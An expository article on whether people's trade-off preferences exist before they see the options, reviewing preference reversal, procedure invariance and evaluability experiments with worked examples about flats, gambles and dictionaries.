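# Do people's trade-off preferences exist before they see the available options?

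## What it would mean for a trade-off preference to exist before the choice

A trade-off preference is how much of one good thing a person would give up for a given amount of another. For example, someone might accept a lower salary for more free time, or higher rent for a shorter commute. Standard economic theory assumes that people bring such preferences to a decision and that choosing only reveals them. Starting in the late 1960s, psychologists and later many economists collected evidence that people's answers depend on how they are asked and what other options are available. Some of them concluded that people often work out a preference only when they need one. The dispute matters for any method that treats people's answers as a record of what they want, from surveys that put a price on clean air to AI systems that learn from human ratings.

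Suppose a tenant must choose between two flats that differ only in commute and rent. One is 20 minutes from work and costs 1,400 a month, and the other is 45 minutes away and costs 1,000. The nearer flat saves 25 minutes each way for an extra 400 a month, or 16 for each minute saved. If a tenant who takes it has weighed commute against rent, each minute must be worth at least 16 a month to them. The choice gives only this lower bound, because a tenant who would pay 17 a minute and one who would pay 60 would both choose the nearer flat.

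The arithmetic doesn't show whether the tenant held that price before seeing the listings, because tenants could choose the same flat for different reasons. One may have known for years that saving a minute of commuting is worth about 20. Another may have no price, only a rule to reject any commute over half an hour and take the cheapest flat left. That rule would pick the nearer flat even at a rent of 3,000, so "at least 16" fits the choice but misdescribes the tenant. A third may have felt torn, then noticed "20 minutes" at the top of the page and decided on that basis.

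### The basic concepts

The options that a person sees at the moment of choosing are the choice set, here two flats. Elicitation is any procedure for getting a person to state or show a preference, such as choosing, rating or naming a price. A value function is a formula that turns an option's scores on several attributes into one number representing how good it is for a person. A simple one for the flats is

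value = −(rent + w × minutes of commute),

where w is the price the person puts on a minute. With w = 20 the nearer flat comes to −1,800 and the farther one to −1,900, so the nearer one wins. With w = 10 the figures are −1,600 and −1,450, and the order flips. At w = 16 both come to −1,720. In this simple case, to hold an exact trade-off preference is to have a w of one's own. The formula treats every minute as worth the same, which nobody need believe; a curved function would do the same work with a rate that changes along the way.

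Now suppose that the letting agent has more flats on the books.

| Commute (minutes) | Rent per month | Best flat if w is |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,800 | above 40 |
| 20 | 1,400 | between 20 and 40 |
| 30 | 1,200 | between 13.3 and 20 |
| 45 | 1,000 | between 6.7 and 13.3 |
| 60 | 900 | below 6.7 |

These five flats form a Pareto front, the set of attainable options in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. A sixth flat, 35 minutes away at 1,300, would lie off the front because the 30-minute flat is both nearer and cheaper. The housing market determines the front, which rules out the sixth flat for everybody, but which of the five suits a given tenant depends on w. A choice from the longer list also gives a narrower range for w. A tenant with this value function who takes the 20-minute flat from all five has a w between 20 and 40.

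Two conditions test whether a person's answers could come from one fixed value function. The first is procedure invariance, which requires that equivalent ways of asking give the same ordering of options. Instead of choosing, the tenant could name the rent at which the 20-minute flat would be as good as the 45-minute flat at 1,000. An answer of 1,300 implies w = 12. If the tenant then takes the nearer flat at 1,400, the answer and the choice violate the condition. In *The construction of preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1995) called procedure invariance fundamental to theories of rational choice. He compared it to weighing two objects, where a pan balance that compares them directly and a sliding scale that weighs them one at a time both show the same object to be heavier.

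The other condition is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the preference between two options not depend on which other options are present. A tenant with w = 18 takes the 20-minute flat from the original pair and the 30-minute flat from the list of five. These choices satisfy the condition because the tenant still ranks the 20-minute flat at 1,400 above the 45-minute flat at 1,000. The tenant would violate it if adding the 30-minute flat led them to rank the 45-minute flat above the 20-minute one.

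### Four readings of an answer

Suppose the tenant takes the nearer flat. On the retrieved reading, w was already settled and the tenant only had to recall it. On the discovered reading, w existed, but the tenant did not know it and could learn it only through experience and practice. On the partial reading, w was only partly settled. The tenant was sure that a minute was worth more than 5 and less than 30, but had no view about the values in between. On the constructed reading, the tenant formed w while answering, partly from cues in the question and the available options.

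| Reading | Same question again | Question in another form | Other options present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | Same answer, apart from random slips | Same ordering | Same ordering of the two flats |
| Discovered | Answers shift at first, then settle at the person's own value | Forms disagree for novices and agree for the experienced | Influence fades with experience |
| Partial | Firm outside the open range, changeable inside it | Forms disagree only inside the range | Extra options tip only the close cases |
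| Constructed | Same answer if the cues, or the memory of the last answer, stay the same | Shifts in a direction that the form explains | Shifts in a direction that the set explains |

Asking the same question twice does little to show whether a preference was retrieved or constructed. People sometimes give different answers on two occasions, but this is consistent with the retrieved reading. As *Does choice change preferences* explains, economists model such variability by adding random components to true, underlying preferences, which an analyst can still recover as long as a stable mechanism governs the variation. A person may also repeat a constructed answer because they remember it. Changing the form of the question or the set of options is more informative, especially when most people's answers shift in the same direction.

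Slovic opens his article with a 1990 passage by Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, and represents people who have values as they have a body temperature and report them with some error. Another calls pitches as they are, and represents people who know their values as they know the multiplication table. The third says of the pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them", and Tversky and Thaler thought he fitted the research on preference best. The umpire who calls pitches as they are matches the retrieved reading in its pure form. The one who calls them as he sees them matches the same reading with noise, or the discovered reading if practice makes him more accurate. The partial reading would need a fourth umpire, who is certain about most pitches and makes up his mind only about those at the edge of the strike zone.

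### Plott's discovered preference hypothesis

The economist Charles Plott gave the discovered reading its standard form in 1996. *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) recounts Plott's view that each individual has coherent preferences, which their decisions do not necessarily reveal. In this view, people are prone to many kinds of bias in unfamiliar tasks, but with sufficient incentives and experience they arrive at "considered choices" that reflect stable underlying preferences. Odd laboratory results would then mostly reflect inexperience. For example, a tenant new to the city might waver whenever the agent words the offer differently, but after two winters of taking the train would know that a minute is worth 22 and no longer be swayed by the wording.

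The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected that Plott kept the rational model wherever it worked and used psychology only to explain its failures, so that rationality counted as latent whenever people did not show it. He compared this to eyesight. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, so the error is evidence of how they judge distance in general. A theory that explains only the illusions and takes accurate sight for granted leaves this out. Kahneman's objection is to Plott's method, and it leaves open whether the underlying preferences exist. Sugden reports that he and three colleagues, Robin Cubitt, Graham Loomes and Chris Starmer, tested this in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Violations of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, often persisted after repeated practice for real money, sometimes in a market.

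Even when people's answers settle down, the reason may not be that they have discovered their own values. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden proposed a rival "shaping" hypothesis, in which people with vague values take the market price as a guide and move towards it. Tufano (2008), in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets*, designed an experiment to distinguish between the two explanations. Two hundred students, randomly split into 32 small markets, first tasted a mixture of vinegar and a soft drink. Over six rounds, they then stated what payment they would need to drink 60 ml more, and the middle bid in each market set the price. If the students were discovering their own values, average bids should have stayed similar across markets, because the students had been assigned to them at random.

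The markets diverged. Differences between them accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in bids in the first round and 57 per cent in the sixth, while the spread inside markets shrank. People's bids had settled near whatever price their own market happened to produce. Tufano also estimated that bids closed about three quarters of the gap to the previous price each round. That estimate is weaker evidence, because bids that only varied randomly around a personal average would also tend to move back towards the middle. The good was unusual and had no outside price, and Tufano notes that another experiment, by Braga and colleagues, found no significant pull of this kind. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with Plott, and it suggests that people start with a partial preference and fill in the missing detail from the market.

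Stable choices also don't prove that people know their own preferences. In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) assigned 646 online participants fixed payoffs for ten fictitious goods. Participants saw only a rough guess of a good's value until they had bought some. They reversed their choices mainly in the early rounds and then became steady, but they left some goods untried, and the earnings they lost through not knowing the values levelled off above zero. Because the experimenters supplied the values, the study can't show that people have such values outside the experiment, but it does show that choices can become steady before people have learned all the values. A tenant who never tries living 45 minutes out may choose consistently for decades and be wrong about their own w.

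Experience may also change the preference it is supposed to reveal. Chapman and Gneezy (2024) distinguish discovering a preference from acquiring a taste and from forming a habit. A commuter who comes to enjoy reading on the train may have discovered an existing preference or developed a lower w, and their choices could look the same either way.

### Preferences with gaps

Kahneman moved towards something like the partial reading. In emails from 2015 that Sugden prints, he wrote that people who give conflicting answers sometimes know which one better fits their "true self". He gave an informal example in which people were asked whether they would buy a new ticket after losing the first, and then whether they would buy one after losing the same sum in cash. They often changed from not buying to buying. When the questions came in the reverse order, they stuck with buying. It looks as if some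 preference was already settled, and one question brought it out better than the other.

A well-known problem describes the same outcomes either as lives saved or as lives lost. People who saw that their answers to the two versions conflicted were "dumbfounded", and neither version felt truer to them. Kahneman concluded that preferences violate completeness, the requirement that a person either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Butler and Loomes (2007), in *Imprecision as an account of the preference reversal phenomenon*, set out to measure this kind of imprecision in preferences. Their model predicts that people will sometimes choose one option but price the other higher, and that these reversals will occur in both directions.

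This reading can fit any result if researchers can widen the open range after seeing the answers. A fair test would first fix the range by asking the tenant, at a series of prices per minute, whether they are sure. It would then check whether wording and extra flats change the answers only within the range where the tenant was unsure.

### Two senses of "constructed"

Slovic limited his case for constructed preferences to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, surgical treatments and homes. He wrote that preferences among these options are "not simply read off some 'master list'"; people build them on the spot. They may start from one number and adjust it, rely on the most prominent attribute, ignore whatever the options share, or add a new consideration that supports one option. His main evidence was the preference reversal, in which people choose one gamble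 but put a higher price on the other.

In *Values and preferences* (2011), Warren, McGraw and Van Boven distinguish two senses in which a preference can be "constructed". In the first, the preference changes across contexts. They argue that preferences are always constructed in this sense, because context influences nearly every aspect of judgement and choice. In the second, a person calculates the preference while judging or choosing. Many preferences are constructed in this sense too, but here it is more useful to ask how much the person calculates, which varies with their goals, cognitive constraints and experience.

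An answer can be fixed before anyone works it out. Few people have memorised the product of 17 and 24, but anyone who calculates it correctly gets 408, whether the question is put as 17 × 24, as 24 × 17 or as the cost of 17 tickets at 24 each. The numbers and the rules of multiplication already determine the answer. The choice between the flats can work the same way. The nearer flat saves 25 minutes each way, which over 20 working days comes to 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours a month, so the extra 400 in rent buys time at 24 an hour. If the tenant turned down overtime at 30 an hour last month to keep their evenings free, and an hour on the train is as bad for them as an hour at the office, they should take the nearer flat. Their existing attitudes implied that each minute off the one-way journey was worth at least 20 a month in rent, even though they had never thought of a price per minute.

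Arbitrariness enters through the inputs to the calculation. If the listing prints the rent in large type and the tenant gives rent more weight for that reason, the calculation may be just as orderly, but its result will depend partly on the type size. This is construction in the sense of context sensitivity, which tests of procedure invariance and the independence of irrelevant alternatives are designed to detect. Not every effect of context is a fault, since a page of flats at around 1,400 gives a newcomer information about what housing costs.

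Some advocates of the view that preferences are constructed have tried to turn construction into a method. In 1993 Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic discussed surveys that ask what people would pay for environmental improvements, a question to which few respondents can have an answer ready. They wanted survey designers to work like architects, helping people build a defensible value step by step, rather than like archaeologists trying to uncover one that already existed. Slovic accepted the consequence that truth then "ultimately resides in the process, rather than in the outcome". But two careful processes might produce different values, with no earlier preference to check them against. The philosopher Douglas MacLean saw the same problem in medicine, where a doctor who frames the options helps create the preference that the patient's consent is supposed to express.

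## Choosing versus naming a price: the preference reversal experiments

Most experiments on preference reversals use gambles, because a gamble has few features and the experimenter can set each of them. People choosing between these gambles must trade off a better chance of winning against a bigger prize.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, made up pairs of bets with almost the same expected value, which is the average result over many plays. One bet in each pair would probably win a modest sum, and the other was a long shot at a larger one. In this pair, the expected values differ by a cent:

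| Bet | Win | Lose | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Anyone who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it. Yet 127 of the 173 students (73 per cent) put the higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Their answers to the six pairs that Lichtenstein and Slovic analysed divide as follows:

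| | Priced the safer bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

The students seemed sure of their choices. They rated the strength of each choice from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). When they chose the safer bet, the average rating was 3.10 if their prices later contradicted the choice and 3.06 if their prices agreed with it. If the partial reading is right, contradictions should be more common when people are unsure, so these ratings are evidence against it, although someone can be sure of a choice and unsure of a price.

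Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people who name a price start from the prize and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. The adjustment needed is tiny for an almost certain $4 but large for a one-in-three chance of $16. The students' prices were on average 7 cents below expected value for the safer bets and $3.56 above it for the long shots. People have no such starting point when they compare two bets directly.

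A second experiment used 49 pairs and asked students for the most they would pay to play each bet. Prices for the long shots fell to about their expected value. When students chose the safer bet, they priced the long shot higher about half the time, compared with 83 per cent in the first experiment. Choices and prices depended on different features of the bets. The more the long shot could lose relative to the safer bet, the more students chose the safer bet (a correlation of 0.82 across the pairs), but the losses had no such effect on prices. A larger prize on the long shot raised its price relative to the safer bet (0.55) but had no effect on choices (−0.03). A student with one settled way of weighing prizes against losses would have used it for both choosing and pricing.

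In the third experiment, 14 men played for real money. Each made every choice and named every price three times. Before the last round, the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. Six men still reversed in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet, and five did so in some pairs.

The experimenter then tried to talk these 11 men out of their contradictory answers, if necessary by describing a "money pump". Suppose someone values the long shot at $7.50 and the safer bet at $3.90 but would rather play the safer bet. They should be willing to buy the long shot for $7.50, swap it for the safer bet and sell that for $3.90. They are then $3.60 poorer and own no bet, and the cycle can begin again. Six men changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing about the money pump. The other two refused, insisting that both answers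 reflected their true feelings. Most of the men treated the contradiction as a mistake once they saw it, as Kahneman's respondents did with the lost ticket. But the experimenter was pressing them to be consistent, so their revisions don't show which answer, if either, they had held beforehand.

Students in a laboratory may have little experience of betting, but Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals when they repeated the study with patrons of a Las Vegas casino in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. The reversals occurred for bets with negative as well as positive expected value. In one pair, both bets were worth nine chips on average, at 25 cents a chip. The gamblers chose the two about equally often, but 87 per cent of those who chose the safer bet set a higher selling price on the long shot. If experience reveals people's settled preferences, as the discovered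 reading holds, casino gamblers should have been among the least likely to reverse.

### Economists try to remove the effect

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tested preference reversals in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), 17 years before Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. They described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". According to Slovic, they listed 13 criticisms and possible artefacts that would make reversals irrelevant to economics, and designed their experiments around them. They paid people according to their answers, in case imaginary bets had made earlier participants careless. They let people say they were indifferent, in case a forced choice had created preferences where none existed. They also checked whether people were asking high prices out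 of a habit of bargaining, and controlled for task order and for changes in income during the session. Economists ran the sessions, in case participants behaved oddly for psychologists.

The reversals persisted in Grether and Plott's experiments and were more frequent with real incentives than without, though economists have since disputed the measure behind that comparison. Grether and Plott wrote that the data, taken at face value, suggested that "no optimization principles of any sort" lay behind even the simplest human choices. Other economists also tried to eliminate the reversals. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel raised the payoffs in 1982, and Reilly put the money on the desk in front of each participant. Reversals were somewhat less frequent in Reilly's experiment, but neither attempt eliminated them.

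Economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This is the best evidence that preferences are discovered, since people with enough practice stopped contradicting themselves. But a penalty for inconsistency only teaches people to make their two answers agree. They can do that by lowering the price they put on the long shot or by choosing it more often, and the penalty doesn't show which is closer to what they wanted. Tufano's vinegar markets raise the same doubt about answers that become stable.

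A reversal could also come from stable preferences that run in a circle, rather than from the method of asking. Someone might prefer the safer bet to the long shot, the long shot to $5 in cash, and $5 in cash to the safer bet. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman devised a way to distinguish the two causes. Suppose a person chooses the safer bet but prices it at $3 and the long shot at $8. The experimenter then offers $5 in cash against each bet. If the person takes the long shot over the cash and the cash over the safer bet, their preferences are circular. If they take the cash over the long shot, they gave a price of $8 for something they would give up for $5.

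Ten per cent of the reversals were circular. The other 90 per cent violated procedure invariance, and nearly two thirds of all reversals came from overpricing the long shot alone. "Overpricing" means that the price was too high to fit the person's choices. Slovic points out that the term doesn't imply that the price was wrong and the choice showed the person's true preference.

The same team found reversals even when the options involved no risk. Offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74 per cent of participants chose the earlier payment. When participants named the smallest immediate sum they would accept instead of each payment, 75 per cent put a higher price on the later one. Someone who discounts the future at about 13.6 per cent a year would value the two payments equally, so most choices implied a higher discount rate and most prices a lower one.

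### Lives against money

Public programmes often trade safety against cost, and here too the method of asking changes the rate. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, first published in 1988, asked people about two road safety programmes:

| Programme | Expected casualties per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| X | 500 | $55 million |
| Y | 570 | $12 million |

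Programme X saves 70 more lives than Y and costs $43 million more, or about $614,000 for each additional life. In a direct choice, 67 per cent of respondents chose X. If those respondents were trading money for lives at some rate, that rate was at least $614,000 a life.

Other groups saw the same table with one of the four figures missing and had to fill in the value that would make the two programmes equally attractive. This task is called matching. If the cost of X is missing, the answer gives an exact rate:

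value of a life = (cost filled in for X − $12 million) / 70.

Someone who writes $40 million values a life at $400,000. That person should choose Y when X costs $55 million, because that is $15 million more than the price at which they would find the two equally good. By this reasoning, only 4 per cent of the matching answers favoured X. The other 96 per cent implied that a life was worth $614,000 or less.

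Different people did the two tasks, so the experiment did not show any individual contradicting themselves. But if the groups were alike, at least 63 in every 100 people would have contradicted themselves if they had done both tasks. A ministry that asked the public to choose would conclude that people wanted X by two to one, while one that used matching would find almost no support for it.

The choosers may not have had a trade-off rate. Tversky and colleagues suggested that choice encourages people to pick whichever option is better on the most important attribute, because that is easier than working out a trade-off and easier to defend. Someone who took X because lives come first would also have taken it at $200 million. Like the tenant with the half-hour rule, that person had no rate to reveal. Matching forces people to produce a rate, but it doesn't show they had one before.

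### Compatibility and prominence

Researchers have proposed two main explanations for why the weights change. According to the compatibility hypothesis, an attribute counts for more when it is on the same scale as the answer. When people name a price in dollars, they can use a prize in dollars directly, but they have to convert a probability. According to the prominence hypothesis, the more important attribute weighs more in choice than in matching. Compatibility mainly explains why people ask so much for bets with a small chance of a large prize, and prominence mainly explains why they choose the programme that saves more lives.

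If compatibility matters, reversals should be rarer when the prizes are not money. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tested this with prizes such as a week's pass to all the cinemas in town or dinner for two at a good restaurant. Reversals fell from 41 per cent with money prizes to 24 per cent. The remaining reversals suggest that the match between prices and money prizes is only part of the cause.

Slovic had found evidence for prominence in 1975, before the hypothesis had a name. He asked people to adjust pairs of options, such as two typists who differed in speed and accuracy, until they were equally good. In a later session, the same people chose between the options they had equated, and they tended to pick the one that was better on the more important attribute. Unlike the road safety study, this shows a mismatch between adjustments and choices made by the same people.

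The two effects can also push in opposite directions. Irwin and colleagues found that people tended to choose cleaner air over an upgraded computer, perhaps because it is easier to give noble reasons for cleaner air, but put a higher cash value on the computer, which has a familiar market price. Forty-one per cent of respondents gave both answers. Surveys that ask people to price environmental goods are therefore open to the same reversal.

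Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) disputed the idea that the weights change. Their data did not fit the contingent weighting theory of Tversky and colleagues, and they proposed that people instead change the rule by which they combine probability and payoff. Under certain conditions, people seemed to add the two when they rated how attractive a gamble was, but to multiply them when they named a price. The same subjective values for money and probability served for both tasks. For a 90 per cent chance of $10 and a 20 per cent chance of $50, multiplying gives $9 and $10, so the long shot gets the higher price. Adding the probability to a hundredth of the prize gives 1.0 and 0.7, so the safer bet gets the higher rating. If Mellers and colleagues are right, people have stable attitudes to money and to chance but no fixed way to combine them. This is a version of the partial reading, in which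 the amount of money that makes up for a lower chance of winning still depends on the task.

### Noise, pricing rules and inattention

Perhaps people do have settled preferences and simply make mistakes when reporting them. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this idea with a simple model. Let *p* be the share of cases in which people truly prefer the safer bet, *r* the chance of a slip in choosing, and *s* the chance of a slip in pricing. Then the two kinds of contradiction should occur with these frequencies:

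chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher = p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s)

chose the long shot, priced the safer bet higher = pr(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)s

If *p* is one half, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, however often people make mistakes. In the first experiment, their rates were 42.5 and 3.1 per cent. No other value of *p* fits the data either, because solving the equations for all four combinations of answers gives *p*(1 − *p*) of about 0.29, and *p*(1 − *p*) can never exceed 0.25.

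This rules out slips that are equally likely in both directions, but noise may still play a part. If people overprice long shots on average and their answers also vary at random, they will produce many reversals of the usual kind and few of the opposite kind. Collins and James (2015) argue that the method of response and noisy choice together explain the reversals. If so, the retrieved reading still fails, because the method of asking pushes answers in a particular direction.

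Another objection concerns the procedure used to elicit prices. In the standard procedure, named after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, the participant names a minimum selling price for a bet and the experimenter draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the participant sells the bet for the amount offered; otherwise they play it. The stated price decides only whether the sale goes ahead, so participants should do best by stating their true minimum. Some economists argued that this holds only if people obey the usual axioms of choice under risk. Someone who violates one of the less central axioms could have consistent preferences and still name prices that appear to reverse them.

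In *Attentional shifts and preference reversals*, Alós-Ferrer, Jaudas and Ritschel (2021) avoided the random offer by drawing two of the gambles that a participant had evaluated and letting the participant play the one with the higher price, so that only the order of the prices mattered. Reversals still occurred. Participants priced the long shot higher in 46.8 per cent of the cases where they chose the safer bet, but priced the safer bet higher in only 5.0 per cent of the cases where they chose the long shot. The delayed payments also count against this objection, since they involved no gamble and so did not test anyone's attitude to risk.

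In the same study, a second group ranked the gambles in sets of six instead of pricing them. The usual reversals fell to 8.6 per cent and the opposite kind rose to 46.4 per cent. This may be partly because most people in this group preferred the safer bet, so even a few slips would make up a large share of the less common long-shot choices. But people chose the long shot in 33 per cent of pairs and ranked it higher in only 25 per cent, which suggests that ranking also shifts answers a little. Counting both kinds, contradictions fell from 36 per cent of pairs with pricing to 18 per cent with ranking, which, like choosing, involves putting the gambles in order without giving them a money value.

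Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also tracked participants' eye movements. The average ratio of looks at payoffs to looks at probabilities was 1.42 when participants priced gambles and 0.73 when they ranked them. Having to answer in money shifted their attention toward the payoffs.

Another version of the objection is that people overprice a long shot because they see it alone and so have nothing to compare its large prize with. Salience theory, developed by the economists Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, predicts that reversals will be rarer when people can see another gamble while pricing. Alós-Ferrer and Ritschel (2022), in *Attention and salience in preference reversals*, tested this in two preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and tests recorded in advance. Online, with 256 participants, the reversal rate was 70.3 per cent with a second gamble in view and 67.5 per cent without one. In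 a laboratory with 64 participants, the rates were 62.6 and 60.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both were in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction.

People looked at the other gamble about twice on average. Each look was associated with a price for the long shot that was only about a tenth of a Swiss franc lower, too little to change the reversal rate. These experiments also confirm the basic effect half a century after the first experiment, under stricter standards of evidence.

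### Choosing and rejecting

Some related effects have not held up. In 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir compared choosing an option with rejecting one, which are the same decision when there are only two options. In each of his problems, one option had marked strengths and weaknesses and the other was unremarkable. In one problem, participants decided which of two parents should have sole custody of a child. When the question was which parent to award custody to, 64 per cent picked the one with the more extreme qualities. When it was which parent to deny custody to, 55 per cent picked the same one. If the wording made no difference, the two figures should add up to about 100 per cent, but they add up to 119. Shafir explained this as a broader form of compatibility, in which people look for strengths when choosing and for weaknesses when rejecting.

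Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, repeated all eight of Shafir's problems in a preregistered study with 1,026 participants. Two problems showed effects like the originals, two showed the opposite and four showed no effect. In the custody problem, the figures added up to 102 per cent. The average effect across all eight problems was almost exactly zero. An earlier multi-laboratory project had also failed to replicate the custody result, but Shafir had objected that it tested only one problem and did not vary the order of the options. Chandrashekar and colleagues addressed both points, although their participants did all eight problems in a row online, whereas Shafir's did two or three on paper with other tasks in between.

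The mixed results fit another explanation, which Wedell proposed in 1997: people feel a greater need to justify a choice than a rejection, so they give more weight to the differences between the options when choosing. They should therefore favour the better option more often when choosing than when rejecting, and the worse option less often. In one lottery problem, 82 per cent chose the more extreme lottery, while 69 per cent kept it when asked which to give up. In a voting problem, only 9 per cent chose the more extreme candidate, but 29 per cent kept that candidate when asked whom to vote against. Participants' ratings of the options also supported Wedell's account, although they gave these ratings after deciding, and the decision may have influenced them. If Wedell is right, people already leaned towards one option, and the wording of the question only strengthened or weakened that leaning.

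## One option at a time or side by side: the evaluability experiments

People choosing between two bets see both, but people pricing bets usually see one at a time. Many preference reversal experiments therefore changed both the form of the answer and the number of options in view. The behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee separated these by asking everyone for a price and varying only how many options they saw. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) compared joint evaluation, in which one person judges the options side by side, with separate evaluation, in which different people each judge one option alone.

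### Two music dictionaries

Hsee asked 116 students in Chicago to imagine that they were studying music and wanted a second-hand music dictionary, for which they planned to pay between $10 and $50. The experiment used two dictionaries, both published in 1993:

| | Entries | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary A | 10,000 | Like new |
| Dictionary B | 20,000 | Torn cover, otherwise like new |

One group saw both dictionaries and said what they would pay for each. Two other groups each saw one dictionary and read that it was the only one in the shop. Students who saw both offered more for B, a highly significant difference (p < 0.001). Students who saw only A offered more than students who saw only B, but the evidence for that difference was weak (p = 0.1). The shift in relative offers between seeing both dictionaries and seeing one was also highly significant. The experiment is therefore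 stronger evidence that seeing the dictionaries together or separately changes what people will pay than that people offer more for A, the thinner dictionary, when they see only one. Everyone answered in dollars, so compatibility between the answer scale and one of the attributes can't explain the shift.

Hsee explained this by evaluability, which is how easily a person can judge whether an attribute's value is good or bad without a comparison. Most students don't know how many entries a music dictionary usually has, so they can't tell whether 10,000 is a lot, but they do know that a torn cover is a defect. A student who sees one dictionary therefore prices it mainly by its cover, while one who sees both notices that B has twice as many entries and takes that into account.

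A value function with invented figures shows how this can reverse the order:

price = 20 + k × (thousands of entries − 15) − 6 if the cover is torn

Here k is the number of dollars that a student adds for each extra thousand entries.

| | Price of A | Price of B |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone, k = 0.2 | 19 | 15 |
| Side by side, k = 1 | 15 | 19 |

The order flips at k = 0.6. The trade-off preference also changes with k. The penalty for a torn cover stays at $6, so an intact cover is worth 6/k thousand entries. The student would give up 30,000 entries for an intact cover at k = 0.2, but only 6,000 at k = 1.

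In another experiment, Hsee checked that participants themselves found one attribute harder to judge. He asked 112 students what salary they would offer a programmer who had to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw only one candidate rated how well they could judge each attribute, from 1 (no idea how good this is) to 4 (a clear idea). Their ratings averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for experience. Students who saw both candidates offered an average of $33,200 to the experienced one and $31,200 to the one with better grades. Those who saw only one offered an average of $26,800 to the experienced candidate and $32,700 to the one with better grades (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999, *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations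 of Options*).

### What a standard adds

Hsee and colleagues also tested the mechanism on a single attribute. They asked 294 students to rate a foreign applicant's potential to succeed in college, from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good), using her score in an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw one score and knew that higher scores were better, but different students received different information about the exam.

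| What the student knew | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average was 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst was 1,100 and the best 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

When students had no standard for comparison, an extra 300 points raised their rating by only 0.7. Students who knew the average sorted the scores into good and bad, and most of the increase in their ratings came between 1,200 and 1,300. Students who knew the range rated the top score 5.3 higher than the bottom one.

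If missing standards cause the reversals, supplying a standard should remove them. Hsee tried this with 202 students and two CD changers. One held 5 discs and had a total harmonic distortion of 0.003 per cent; the other held 20 and had a distortion of 0.01 per cent. All the students read that lower distortion meant better sound. Half also read that distortion in most models ranged from 0.002 per cent (best) to 0.012 per cent (worst).

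| | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| No range, side by side | $228 | $204 |
| No range, alone | $212 | $256 |
| Range given, side by side | $222 | $186 |
| Range given, alone | $222 | $177 |

The reversal disappeared when students were given one sentence about the market. Those who saw only the 20-disc changer then offered $177 for it, down from $256 and close to what students offered when they could compare.

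More information doesn't always make the modes agree, however. Hsee described two televisions to 98 students, with scores for picture clarity and warranty of 90 and 9 for the first and 40 and 18 for the second. When both scores were just numbers, students offered more for the first television in both modes, though the difference wasn't significant when they saw it alone. Hsee then told the students that the warranty score was its length in months. They could now judge the warranty but not the picture clarity, and their preferences reversed between the modes.

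### Paying less for more

In the experiments described so far, each option was better in one respect. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, used pairs in which one option was worth more. He described two dinnerware sets in a clearance sale to 104 students. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all in good condition: eight dinner plates, eight bowls and eight dessert plates. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. It had 31 intact pieces, including everything in the smaller set.

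| | Larger set (31 intact, 9 broken) | Smaller set (24 intact) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | $23.25 | $32.69 |
| Side by side | $32.03 | $29.70 |

Students who saw one set could hardly know whether 24 or 31 intact pieces was a good number for the money, but they could see whether the set was complete. Ice cream produced the same pattern. People who saw only one serving offered $2.26 for 7 ounces heaped over the top of a 5-ounce cup and $1.66 for 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup that looked half empty. People who saw both offered $1.56 for the 7 ounces and $1.85 for the 8. In a third study, each student judged only one gift. Those told about a $45 scarf, from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50, thought the friend who gave it more generous than did those told about a $55 coat, from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500.

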